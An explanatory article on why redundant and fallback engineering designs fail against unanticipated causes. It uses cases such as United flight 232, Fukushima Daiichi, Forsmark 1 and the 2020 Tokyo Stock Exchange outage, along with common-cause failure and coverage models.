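# Why redundant and fallback designs miss failures nobody anticipated

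## What redundancy and fallback do, and what they assume

Redundancy means giving a system more components than its task needs, so that it keeps working when some of them fail. A fallback is a different, usually simpler, way of working that a system switches to when its normal one fails. Airliners, power stations and computer networks depend on both. Engineers choose these protections with particular failures in mind, and the protections may do little against others. In July 1989, for example, United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, lost three separate hydraulic systems within about a minute.

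### United Airlines flight 232

The DC-10, a wide-body airliner from McDonnell Douglas, had one engine under each wing and one in the tail. Air pushed too hard on its rudder, elevators and ailerons for a pilot to move them by hand, so pressurized hydraulic fluid moved them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the arrangement in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990). Three hydraulic systems ran all the time and shared no fluid. Each took its power from a different engine, through a main pump and a reserve pump, and two of the three systems powered each control surface. One system was enough to continue the flight and land. If an engine stopped, motor pumps could power its hydraulic system from another one. The No. 3 system also had two electric backup pumps, and in an emergency the crew could lower a small generator into the airstream to drive one of them.

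The designers had thought about flying engine parts too. They ran the pipes along different sides of the fuselage and kept the No. 3 lines out of the rearmost part of the tail, where fragments of the tail engine were most likely to hit. In January 1970 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had made it a special condition of approval that the aircraft have features to minimise the damage if an engine rotor failed. Douglas replied on 1 July that its layout made it "extremely remote" that the failure of one engine or system would harm the others, and the FAA accepted the answer sixteen days later. The FAA noted in a later review, *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, that there was no formal guidance at the time on protecting an aircraft from engine debris. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline all thought it so improbable that the three systems would be lost together that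 nobody wrote a procedure for it.

On 19 July 1989, the flight was 67 minutes out of Denver with 296 people aboard when the fan disk of the tail engine broke apart. A fatigue crack had been growing from a flaw in the disk, the heavy titanium wheel that carries the fan blades. According to the NTSB, fragments cut the pipes of systems No. 1 and No. 3 in the right half of the tailplane. The pumps of system No. 2 were on the tail engine, directly below the fan, and the break-up tore away parts of that system and its supply hoses. All three systems lost their fluid. The crew steered with the thrust of the two wing engines for about 44 minutes and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. The official death toll was 111, which excludes a passenger who died of his injuries 31 days later.

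The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems, and recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power. The earlier accidents it listed show that a fourth system can help, but not against an event that disables all four. In 1981 the fan assembly of a Lockheed L-1011's tail engine broke loose over New Jersey and disabled three of the four hydraulic systems, but the aircraft landed safely using the remaining one. In August 1985 a pressure bulkhead burst in a Japan Airlines Boeing 747, part of the tail broke off, and all four systems drained. More than 500 people died.

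### Faults, failures and kinds of protection

A fault is a defect or disturbance inside a system, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver its service. Which word applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The flaw in the titanium was a fault in the disk. The burst was a failure of the disk, but for the aircraft as a whole it was a fault that the hydraulic design should have tolerated. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues), a standard source for this vocabulary, lists fault tolerance alongside fault prevention, removal and forecasting. Redundancy and fallback are forms of fault tolerance, but they depend heavily on forecasting. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) also counts it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe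 what the system was for.

Redundancy comes in several forms. In active redundancy, all the units work at once and the rest carry the load if one fails, as with the engines of an airliner. A standby unit, such as a hospital's emergency generator, stays idle until it is needed. In voting, several units do the same calculation and the system uses the majority result. Failover is the automatic switch from a failed component to a spare that does the same job.

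A fallback does the same job in a different way. On smaller aircraft, a pilot who loses hydraulic power can sometimes still move the controls by muscle, through cables. The DC-10 had no such provision, so the crew had to invent a fallback, steering by engine thrust, and it worked poorly. The NTSB put qualified DC-10 pilots in a simulator with the same damage and found that a thrust change could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its effect. This delay made landing at a chosen point and speed largely a matter of luck, and training would not have helped.

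Many fallbacks aim for a safe state, such as a stopped vehicle or a shut-down reactor. This works for systems that are allowed to stop. A train that brakes whenever a signal goes dark will run late, but its designer can make it halt on any doubtful reading without working out the cause. An aircraft in cruise cannot stop, so whatever takes over must be able to fly it down and land it, and wrongly shutting off a healthy component is itself a risk. Designers of systems that must keep working therefore need to know much more in advance about what can go wrong.

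### The arithmetic

The case for redundancy rests on a multiplication. The chance that two units both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails, given that the first has:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of the other, the last term is P(B). Two independent units that each fail with probability 0.01 then fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the risk with one unit.

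A two-out-of-three voting arrangement fails when at least two of its units fail. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³, so the total probability of failure is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0003 when p is 0.01. That is about three times the figure for the simple pair, despite using 50% more hardware. Designers accept this because the pair's figure holds only if something can tell which unit is faulty. A disagreement between two computers does not show which one is wrong, but a majority among three usually does. The formula also assumes that the voter never errs, and voting is less reliable than a single unit when p is above 0.5.

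Majority voting goes back to John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), which grew out of lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. Computers at the time contained thousands of vacuum tubes, which failed often. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and taking the result that most of them produced. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), duplication was not new, but engineers had lacked the insight that a whole could be more reliable than any of its parts.

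Downer, who studies aviation regulation, adds that the multiplication soon came to be used as proof of reliability too. The FAA expects a safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long for any laboratory test. But if two independent units each have a 0.00003 probability of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is just under one in a billion. Each unit then fails about once in 33,000 hours, which a test programme can hope to observe. The rest of the calculated reliability depends on the assumption that the units fail independently. If that assumption is wrong, the calculated figure can be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and tests of the single units will not reveal the error.

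Extra units can also do harm. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The risk of catastrophe per flight is then about 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four. An aircraft with four engines will almost never lose them all without an explosion, but an explosion is nearly twice as likely as with two. Downer reports that Boeing, using very different probabilities, has argued that its 777 is safer with two engines for this reason. Similarly, the aircraft on flight 232 could fly without the thrust of its tail engine but could not survive the way that engine failed.

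### What a designer has to foresee

These sums describe a real machine only if its designer knows in advance which faults will occur and whether they are independent. The DC-10's approval depended partly on such knowledge about its engine disks. An engine casing can stop a broken fan blade, but a broken disk carries far too much energy to be stopped, so the rules required disks strong enough not to break. General Electric, which made the engine, calculated that a disk would run for at least 54,000 take-off and landing cycles before a crack began. The FAA divided by three and allowed 18,000. The disk on flight 232 burst at 15,503. The NTSB explained that the calculation assumed a disk without defects, but this one had a defect from the start, so a crack began growing almost at once. A safety factor of three is a reasonable precaution against an inaccurate estimate of how long sound metal lasts,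 but it was the wrong kind of precaution against a defect in the metal.

At the other level, the three hydraulic systems were independent in function, since a leak or a dead pump in one did not affect the others. But they ran close together in the tail, where space was short, and the FAA later concluded that this had compromised their independence. If a disk burst and the first two systems were lost, the chance of losing the third was much higher than the small probability used in the multiplication. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared cause disables several components.

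A designer must also know how a fault will show itself. The machine or pilot that switches to the spare acts on signs such as zero pressure, a missing signal, or a reading that disagrees with the others. A broken sensor that keeps producing believable numbers gives no such sign, so it stays in use. An idle spare can also break without any sign, which engineers call a latent fault. Downer cites the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which the FAA criticised in 1995 because its reserve part could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one further failure from disaster. Coverage is the probability that the system detects a fault, once it has occurred, and handles it correctly. The multiplication above implicitly sets it to one. On flight 232, the hydraulic failure was easy to detect, because the gauges read zero while the crew was still working through the engine shutdown checklist.

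A designer who provides a spare or a fallback is also predicting what state the system will be in after a fault. On the DC-10, every reserve depended on the same prediction, that there would still be fluid to pump. The reserve pumps, motor pumps, electric pumps and generator were all there in case a system lost its power, but without fluid, none of them could restore pressure. The crew lowered the generator, and no pressure came back.

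### Three kinds of miss

Foresight can fail in different ways, which need different remedies. Sometimes nobody has imagined the failure. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash above the Indian Ocean. The ash clogged its four engines, which stopped one after another. They restarted once the aircraft had sunk out of the cloud, and the crew landed at Jakarta. According to Downer, nobody had considered ash. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines, but thought it so unlikely that airlines taught pilots to interpret signs of it as an instrument fault. The industry's estimate of that likelihood covered only the causes engineers knew about.

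The failure on Flight 232 was one that people had imagined and then dismissed as too rare. The FAA had named rotor failure in its special condition, and Douglas had routed pipes with debris in mind. Jim Burnett, a member of the NTSB, dissented on the probable cause and called the event "foreseeable, even though remote". He pointed out that soon after the crash Douglas had a valve ready that shuts off the No. 3 hydraulic system ahead of the tail when its fluid runs low, and that airlines could fit it to aircraft already in service. The accident record supports his view that the event was foreseeable. In April 1970, ten weeks before Douglas sent its letter, a fan disk with the same type of flaw in its titanium burst on a DC-8 taking off from Rome, and fire destroyed the aircraft. The Board found that the valve should protect a DC-10 against a similar burst in the tail engine but adds no margin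 if a wing engine damages the hydraulics.

Designers also plan for some failures but handle them wrongly. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards and set off its stall warnings. Downer attributes this to a faulty accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in speed. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a dead accelerometer would always put out zero volts. This one put out a high voltage, which the flight computer could not interpret correctly.

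These categories overlap. Flight 232 could also be classed as wrong handling, since the pipes were routed to protect them from debris and the routing proved inadequate. The distinction still helps engineers decide what to do. They can expose a bad plan by provoking the fault on a test bench, and correct a bad probability by checking accident records. Before June 1982, neither method would have revealed the danger of volcanic ash, except by luck.

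## Common causes that disable every copy at once

The volcanic ash of June 1982 stopped all four engines of the British Airways 747 because all four drew in the same air. Engineers analyse a common-cause failure in two parts. The root cause is the most basic reason why a unit fails, here the ash. The coupling factor is the shared condition that exposes all the units to that cause, here the air. On flight 232, the root cause was the defect that burst the disk, and the coupling factor was the cramped space in the tail that the three hydraulic systems shared.

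A common cause failure requires both a root cause and a coupling factor, which is something the components share that exposes them all to that cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a field study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of sand in the flow from an oil well, which can wear out two valves if they are similar and in the same pipe. It also describes a technician who makes the same calibration error on every level sensor of a tank. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, lists the usual coupling factors: the same design, hardware, software, location, environment, procedures, and installation or maintenance staff. A drawing of the plant shows which components share a location, but not which share a maintenance crew.

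A designer can remove either the root cause or the coupling factor that exposes every copy to it. A sand filter removes a root cause, and moving one of two sensors to another stretch of pipe removes a coupling factor. Some root causes, such as snow, sea spray or the acidity of the oil, are outside anyone's control, so the designer can only work on the coupling. Others persist because nobody looks for them. Hauge and colleagues found that technicians often replaced a failed detector with another of the same type, or freed a stuck valve with lubricant, without asking why it had failed.

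### The beta factor

In the mid-1970s K. N. Fleming, working on nuclear safety, proposed a simple correction to the multiplication of probabilities. Let q be the probability that a unit fails when needed. A share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit in the group, and the rest are independent. Two units can then fail together either by coincidence or through a common cause:

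P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)q)² + βq

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.009², or 0.000081, and the second, βq, is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 that full independence would give. A third unit reduces the first term to 0.009³, less than one in a million, but does not change the second, so the total is still about 0.0010. If the failures were independent, three units would fail together only once in a million demands. The total cannot fall below βq, however many units the designer adds. Halving β helps much more than adding a third unit, since it lowers the total for two units to about 0.0006.

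The correction also narrows the gap between a pair and a two-out-of-three vote. Under independence, the vote was about three times as likely to fail as the pair. With β at 0.1, the failure probabilities are about 0.0012 for the vote and 0.0011 for the pair, because the common-cause term dominates both.

For latent faults in idle safety equipment, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand, where λ is the rate at which such faults arise in a unit and τ is the time between tests:

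Two units, one needed: [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

Three units, two needed: [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2

The last term is the same in both because a common fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half the test interval on average, whatever the voting arrangement. Adding units does not reduce this term, but testing twice as often halves it, provided that the test reveals the fault.

### Partial losses and the alpha factor

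The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, but in practice a common cause may disable only two pumps out of four. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found 20 published versions of the model and report that the original works well for pairs but underestimates the reliability operators observe in larger groups.

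The alpha-factor model, which US nuclear risk studies mostly use, keeps a separate count for each size of loss. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, define αₖ as the fraction of failure events in which exactly k units of a group of m fail:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of recorded events with k failed units. An analyst then converts these fractions into the probability Qₖ that a common cause disables one particular set of k units. If operators test all the units together, the conversion is

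Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Qₜ

Qₜ is the total failure probability of one unit (called q earlier), αₜ is α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ, and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose which k − 1 of the other m − 1 units fail with a given unit.

Suppose a group of three pumps has a record of 100 failure events: 95 in which one pump failed, 3 in which two failed and 2 in which all three failed. The alphas are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and αₜ is 1.07. If each pump fails with probability 0.01, the probability that a common cause disables all three is about 0.00056. For each of the three possible pairs, the probability that a common cause disables just that pair is about 0.00028.

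An analyst using the beta-factor model on the same record would count 107 failed pumps, 12 of them in common-cause events, and set β at about 11%. That gives a probability of 0.0011 for losing all three pumps, about twice the alpha-factor figure, so the model overstates the risk to a plant that needs only one pump. If the plant needs two, the model understates the risk, giving a probability of about 0.0014 for losing at least two pumps, compared with 0.0016 from the alpha-factor model.

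An operator can use the same numbers to assess the risk after a pump fails. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the cause is unknown, the probability of a common-cause loss of k particular units, given that one of them is down, is Qₖ divided by Qₜ. In the example, one pump's failure raises the probability that all three are down a hundredfold, from 0.00056 to 0.056. If the other two pumps then pass a test, the probability falls again. The authors, who work for a company that sells risk software, note that the calculated increase can be large enough to stop a plant from operating.

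### How the assumed values compare with the record

For a long time the Norwegian oil and gas industry took its β values mostly from expert judgement and nuclear figures. To replace these, Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, covering three to four years at each. They studied safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that shut a plant down or warn of fire and gas. They met with each installation's staff for three to five days and classified every failure. The β estimates use only dangerous failures that automatic checks missed and that a test or real emergency revealed.

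| Equipment | β in the industry's 2013 handbook | Estimates from the field data | New value proposed by Hauge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 10–24% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 5% | 13–23% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 36–52% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11–22% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 16–27% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 7% | 15–29% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 13–43% | 15% |

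The proposed values are two to four times the old ones, and all exceed 10%, the highest β that a designer can get for sensors and valves from the checklist in IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems. Since the failure probability cannot fall below βq, a β that is too low by a factor of two makes the calculated risk of a redundant system too low by almost the same factor.

The estimates vary so widely partly because analysts can compute β from the same events in several ways. The installations had 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, and 54 of them failed. Of these, 41 failed on their own, and 13 failed in three common-cause events that involved nine, two and two transmitters. The methods give different results mostly because of the event with nine failures. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%. Counting each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters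 gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third method, which accounts for the size of the group, gives 18% for an assumed group of nine.

The field estimates may be somewhat high because the team also counted simultaneous failures of components that did not back each other up, such as two single valves on neighbouring sections of pipe. They acknowledge that this makes the simplest estimate conservative, and set most of their proposed values below the estimates. Even so, almost every estimate is at least double the handbook figure, a gap that is hard to explain by this overcounting alone. The averages also hide wide variation between installations. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% on one installation to 40% on another, and on one installation every recorded fire damper failure had a common cause.

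The US nuclear record is much longer. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' reports of events and equipment failures, and enter common-cause events in a database for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report 164 events for 1997–2001, or about 33 a year, and 13 for 2017–2020, or about three a year. Events that disabled a whole group of components fell from 25 to two. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, they give an α₂ of about 0.011, which corresponds to a β of around 2% for a pair tested together. So the Norwegian finding doesn't apply to every industry. NRC staff have also warned that some modelling choices can exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure.

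The decline is good for safety, but it leaves less and less data for estimates. Analysts start from a prior, an initial estimate based on a wider pool of equipment, and adjust it as failures of the particular type accumulate. For some types, there are almost no failures to use. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) describes a class of turbine-driven emergency pumps for which only five US plants have more than one pump. From 2006 to 2020, these pumps had no common-cause events and at most one independent failure. The published values for these pumps are therefore close or equal to the prior, which is based on other equipment.

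The choice of prior can matter a great deal. In the 2026 paper, the average prior for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, is two to three times the general one, while the prior for pumps is 40 to 70% lower. The spread is similar when the data are sorted by cause. Environmental causes are two to three times as likely as the average cause to disable several units.

### Counting causes that nobody has named

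Common-cause models let redundancy calculations account for failures that engineers haven't thought of. An analyst can attribute 12% of a component's failures to common causes (a β of 12%) without identifying those causes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) uses common-cause terms to represent significant dependencies whose mechanisms the plant model leaves out. The analyst models known mechanisms, such as a shared power supply, explicitly where possible and uses the common-cause terms to cover the rest.

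The Norwegian data suggest that it is possible to estimate how often these failures will occur without foreseeing each cause. On one installation, all the emergency valves on the riser pipes closed properly in normal operation but would not close at low pressure, when they were needed. According to the maintenance record, the causes were oxidised aluminium gaskets and a creased spring. Elsewhere, somebody had installed 11 valves that open on loss of power instead of valves that close. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test for reasons nobody established, and the same six failed again two years later. No designer would have listed all of these in advance, but such failures happened often enough for Hauge and colleagues to estimate their rate in similar equipment.

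The estimate holds only if future failures resemble recorded ones. O'Connor and Mosleh describe the alpha factor in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* as an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures, so it depends on which plants and years supplied the data. US analysts now use a moving window of 15 years. A cause that occurs once in several centuries will probably not appear in that window, and when it does occur, it may do far more damage than the average recorded failure.

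The model is also limited because it makes the risk of common-cause failure, βq, proportional to q. If a manufacturer makes each generator ten times as reliable and β stays the same, the calculated risk of losing them all falls tenfold. That is reasonable for bad gaskets, since better manufacture also removes many shared defects. It makes no sense for a flood, which stops reliable and unreliable generators alike.

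The models also usually group components by type. The IAEA guidance says that analysts generally treat fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, though it warns about identical parts inside them. But water in a basement can disable a generator, a battery and a switchboard at once. The analysis includes such a flood only if someone anticipates it and adds it explicitly.

### Fukushima Daiichi

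Designers deal with large external events mainly through the design basis, the list of events that a system is designed and officially required to withstand. At Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast, the list included a tsunami. The original 1966 licence was based on a height of 3.1 metres, the level at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The ground was 10 metres above sea level at reactors 1 to 4 and 13 metres at reactors 5 and 6. On these assumptions the buildings would stay dry, so there was no strong reason to keep electrical equipment out of the basements.

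The plant had thirteen emergency diesel generators. Most were in the turbine building basements, and most were cooled by seawater from pumps on the shore, about 4 metres above sea level. Much of the switchgear, the cabinets of circuit breakers that connect generators to the equipment they power, was also in the basements or on the ground floor.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and the emergency generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the area around reactors 1 to 4. The water wrecked the seawater pumps and entered the buildings, knocking out all alternating current at reactors 1 to 4 and battery power at reactors 1, 2 and 4. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

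According to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident, one generator, at reactor 6, kept running. Its survival shows how many coupling factors a spare has to avoid. In the 1990s, TEPCO had added three air-cooled generators, which did not depend on the seawater pumps. Two of them, serving reactors 2 and 4, stood on the ground floor of a separate building and were still usable after the flood, but their switchgear was in the basement below and went under water. The third stood on higher ground at reactor 6, and its switchgear stayed dry. The other two generators at reactor 6 also stayed dry, but they stopped because they lost their seawater cooling. Operators used the surviving generator to supply reactor 6 and later reactor 5, and both shut down safely.

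At Fukushima, one flood disabled the generators of several reactors within minutes. No β (the fraction of failures that share a common cause) estimated from ordinary generator failures would have predicted this. US analysts, for example, collect common-cause events separately for each reactor. Ma and colleagues report a concern that applying the resulting values to generators at neighbouring reactors would be too pessimistic, because failures at different reactors are probably less closely linked in most cases. That may be right for faulty parts and maintenance errors, but it does not hold for a flood that reaches several reactors at once.

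As with flight 232, people had considered a tsunami like this one and had not acted on it. In 2002 a Japanese government body for earthquake research concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. TEPCO engineers used this assumption in a trial calculation in 2008 and obtained a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The company doubted the assumption, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it, and had built no new defences by 2011. Japan's parliamentary investigation commission reported in 2012 that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.

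### Forsmark 1

Five years earlier, the Swedish reactor Forsmark 1 had come close to losing its emergency power. It had four parallel sets of safety equipment, called trains, and two were enough to cool the reactor. Each train had its own diesel generator and its own battery-backed supply for instruments and controls.

On 25 July 2006, work in the switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit. The plant disconnected from the 400-kilovolt grid, and its internal voltage dropped, then jumped to about 120% of normal. The surge reached the battery-backed power supplies of all four trains. Each supply converts alternating current to direct current, which charges a battery, and then converts it back. In a surge, the charging side should shut off first and leave the battery to feed the output. In two of the trains, the output side also shut off, so the batteries were intact but supplied no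 power.

The diesel generators did not protect those two trains. All four started, but each could connect to its train only after a sensor confirmed its speed, and the sensors drew their power from the battery-backed supply. Two generators therefore ran without delivering power. The control room also lost some displays. After about 22 minutes, the operators restored power to the two trains by hand.

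The reactor had shut down automatically, and the other two trains kept it cool throughout, partly because the plant was designed to need only half of its trains. But the design does not explain why the battery-backed supplies in those two trains stayed on. They were of the same type as the two that failed and had met the same surge, and small differences in the voltage or in how individual units responded seem to have kept them running. In an alpha-factor record, the event is a loss of two units out of four. An analyst can give some weight to the possibility that the surge would have shut off all four, but has to judge how much.

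## Detecting a failure, switching over and running on the fallback

At Forsmark, two of the four diesel generators ran but supplied no power, because each depended on a speed sensor that was not working. A failover needs more than a working spare. Something has to detect the fault and decide that it justifies a switch. Then the switch has to work, the spare has to carry the load, and the system eventually has to return to its normal arrangement.

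### Coverage

Coverage, c, is the probability that detection, decision and switching all work when a unit fails. Suppose that n units run at once, that any one of them can do the whole job, and that each fails independently with probability q. If the system handles a fault correctly, it disconnects the faulty unit and carries on, but a missed fault brings down the whole system, for example because a faulty computer keeps sending wrong commands.

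Each unit can then end up in one of three conditions. It still works (probability 1 − q), it has failed and the system has disconnected it (cq), or it has failed and remains connected, which has probability q(1 − c). The system survives only if no failed unit remains connected. The probability of that is 1 − q(1 − c) for one unit and the nth power of this for all n. But this includes the case where the system has correctly disconnected every unit and has none left, which has probability (cq)ⁿ. Subtracting it gives

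P(system survives) = (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ − (cq)ⁿ

With q at 0.01, the probability that the system fails is as follows.

| Units | c = 1 | c = 0.999 | c = 0.99 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.00030 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000040 | 0.00040 | 0.0020 |

At 95% coverage, adding a third unit makes total failure more likely. It almost removes the risk of running out of units, but that risk was already below 0.0001 with two, and each unit adds a 0.0005 risk that a missed fault brings everything down. The same formula applies to Downer's imaginary aircraft, which was safer with two engines than with four. There, the fault that nothing can contain is an explosion, q is 0.1 and c is 0.9.

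Adding a second unit improves reliability only if c is above 0.5. Adding a third improves it further only if 1 − c is smaller than about q, so more reliable units need better coverage. Coverage has to exceed about 99% when q is 0.01, and about 99.9% when q is 0.001. If a designer buys better units but keeps the old fault detection, the third unit may make the system less reliable.

The formula assumes that a missed fault brings down the whole system, but in many systems it harms only part of the service. If one of ten web servers returns errors and nobody notices, roughly a tenth of visitors are affected, and with twenty servers it would be a twentieth. Whether the harm is limited in this way depends on how the units work together.

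### Faults that the detector misses

Many detectors rely on heartbeats, which are short signals that a component sends at regular intervals. When the heartbeats stop, the detector marks the component as failed. This suits components that either work properly or stop. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes other kinds of fault in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. A program's request handler can be stuck while the part that sends heartbeats still runs. A network link can pass a connection test but be too slow to use.

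A system has a gray failure when at least one application that uses it finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitoring finds it healthy. In one type of incident at Azure, a faulty driver cut a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) off from the network. The management software that restarts broken machines received the virtual machine's heartbeats through the physical host, by a path that did not depend on the lost connection, so it kept recording the machine as healthy until a customer complained.

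Gray failures can also make redundancy harmful. A data-centre network has several core switches, and when one stops, the network sends traffic through the others. When a switch silently drops some packets, the network usually keeps using it. Suppose that a request goes out to m servers and has to wait for nearly all of them, and that each message takes one of n core switches at random. The probability that the request passes through a particular switch is

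1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ

With 16 switches and 100 servers, this is 99.8%, so one bad switch can delay almost every request, and each additional switch is another that can go bad. In such a network, the harsh assumption in the coverage formula is nearly true.

Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on experience at one company and give no count. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) at least shows that many such faults have occurred. It gathered 101 reports in which engineers and operators described hardware that still worked but much more slowly than it should, including processors that ran at half speed for lack of power.

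Slow components make it hard to decide whether to switch, because a detector that waits for an answer cannot distinguish a slow server from a dead one. If it waits too long, users suffer, and if it gives up too early, it removes healthy servers. Helland argues in *Fail fast is failing fast* that this decision used to be easy, because servers and networks responded at a predictable speed and an operator could remove sick servers quickly while rarely removing a healthy one. Response times in large shared systems vary much more, so removing servers quickly is more likely to remove healthy ones.

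A better detector would measure what users experience. Huang and colleagues suggest reading performance counters inside virtual machines and sending test traffic between servers. But they note that a cloud provider cannot follow how every customer uses its system, and that frequent test traffic adds load to a system that may already be struggling. The detector's measurements will therefore still differ somewhat from what users experience.

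### The Tokyo Stock Exchange, October 2020

A system can detect a failure correctly and still not switch to its backup. On 1 October 2020 the Tokyo Stock Exchange halted trading in all listed shares for the whole day because a spare storage device did not take over from a broken one. The exchange's trading system, arrowhead, had about 350 servers. According to Data Center Knowledge's *How One Piece of Hardware Took Down a $6 Trillion Stock Market*, two shared disk devices stored management data for those servers, including the IDs and passwords for the terminals that monitored trading. If one device failed, the other was supposed to take over within 30 seconds, according to the exchange's own report, quoted in FTF News' *Why Did the Tokyo Stock Exchange Halt Trading*.

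That report, Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Report on the Cash Equity Trading System Failure on Oct. 1* (2020), dates the first sign of trouble to 7:04 a.m., when many messages indicated problems accessing device 1. The screens that staff used to supervise trading stopped working, and some market data did not go out. At 7:55 the exchange and Fujitsu, which had developed the system, confirmed that a memory fault had brought down device 1's control unit and that device 2 had not taken over. Staff kept trying to switch to device 2 but could not. At 8:36, 24 minutes before the market was due to open, the exchange announced the halt. Staff normally stopped the market from the supervision screens, but that function needed to read the failed storage, so they had to use a workaround.

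*Internal Structure of Shared Disk Device* (2020), a diagram from the exchange's parent company, Japan Exchange Group, shows a control unit in each device and a heartbeat link between the two. According to the notes, device 1 detected its memory fault, but its control unit followed a stored setting that did not trigger an automatic switch for failures caused by memory faults. Jiji Press reported in *TSE to Come Up with Trade Resumption Rules Next Spring* (2020) that the setting had been wrong since an upgrade in September 2015 because of an error in Fujitsu's manual. On 4 October the Tokyo Stock Exchange changed the setting and confirmed that the automatic switch now worked.

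The exchange also had no good way to resume trading. It could have restarted the system and opened the market later that day, but a restart would have cancelled orders that brokers had already placed. An executive told reporters that neither the exchange's rules nor the brokers' procedures covered resuming trading this way. After consulting market participants, the exchange judged that a restart would cause confusion and kept the market closed.

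A switchover had failed at the exchange before, in February 2012. A hardware fault occurred, the switch to the spare did not complete, and trading in 241 issues stopped until 12:30 (Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2020). The exchange could have responded by testing the switchover more thoroughly, but it would not have learned from that outage which setting was wrong in a system it upgraded three years later.

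### What injected faults can measure

Before the system went live, the exchange tested the switchover by cutting the heartbeat link between the two devices, and the automatic switch happened promptly. This properly tested how device 2 responds when it stops receiving device 1's heartbeat. The memory fault triggered a different process, in which device 1 detected its own fault and looked up how to respond.

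Engineers commonly estimate coverage this way, by causing faults deliberately and counting how many the system handles. If it handles all of 3,000 faults chosen at random from a list, they can claim with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9% for faults on that list. Coverage in service is an average over listed and unlisted faults:

c = (1 − u) × c(listed) + u × c(unlisted)

Here u is the share of real faults whose type is not on the list. Suppose listed faults have a coverage of 99.9%, 5% of real faults are unlisted, and the system handles half of those. Overall coverage is then 97.4%. For three units with q at 0.01, the probability of failure is about 0.0008, some 25 times the probability calculated from the test result alone. More injections from the same list would make the estimate of c(listed) more precise but would provide no information about u or the coverage of unlisted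 faults. An engineer can estimate u only from faults that have occurred in service, and a new system has no such record.

### Latent faults and test intervals

The wrong setting in Tokyo was a latent fault that lasted five years. Idle equipment also breaks physically. If faults arise in a standby unit at a constant rate λ, and nothing reveals them except a test every T hours, then the probability that the unit is broken t hours after a good test is about λt. It rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next, so on average it is

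average unavailability ≈ λT/2

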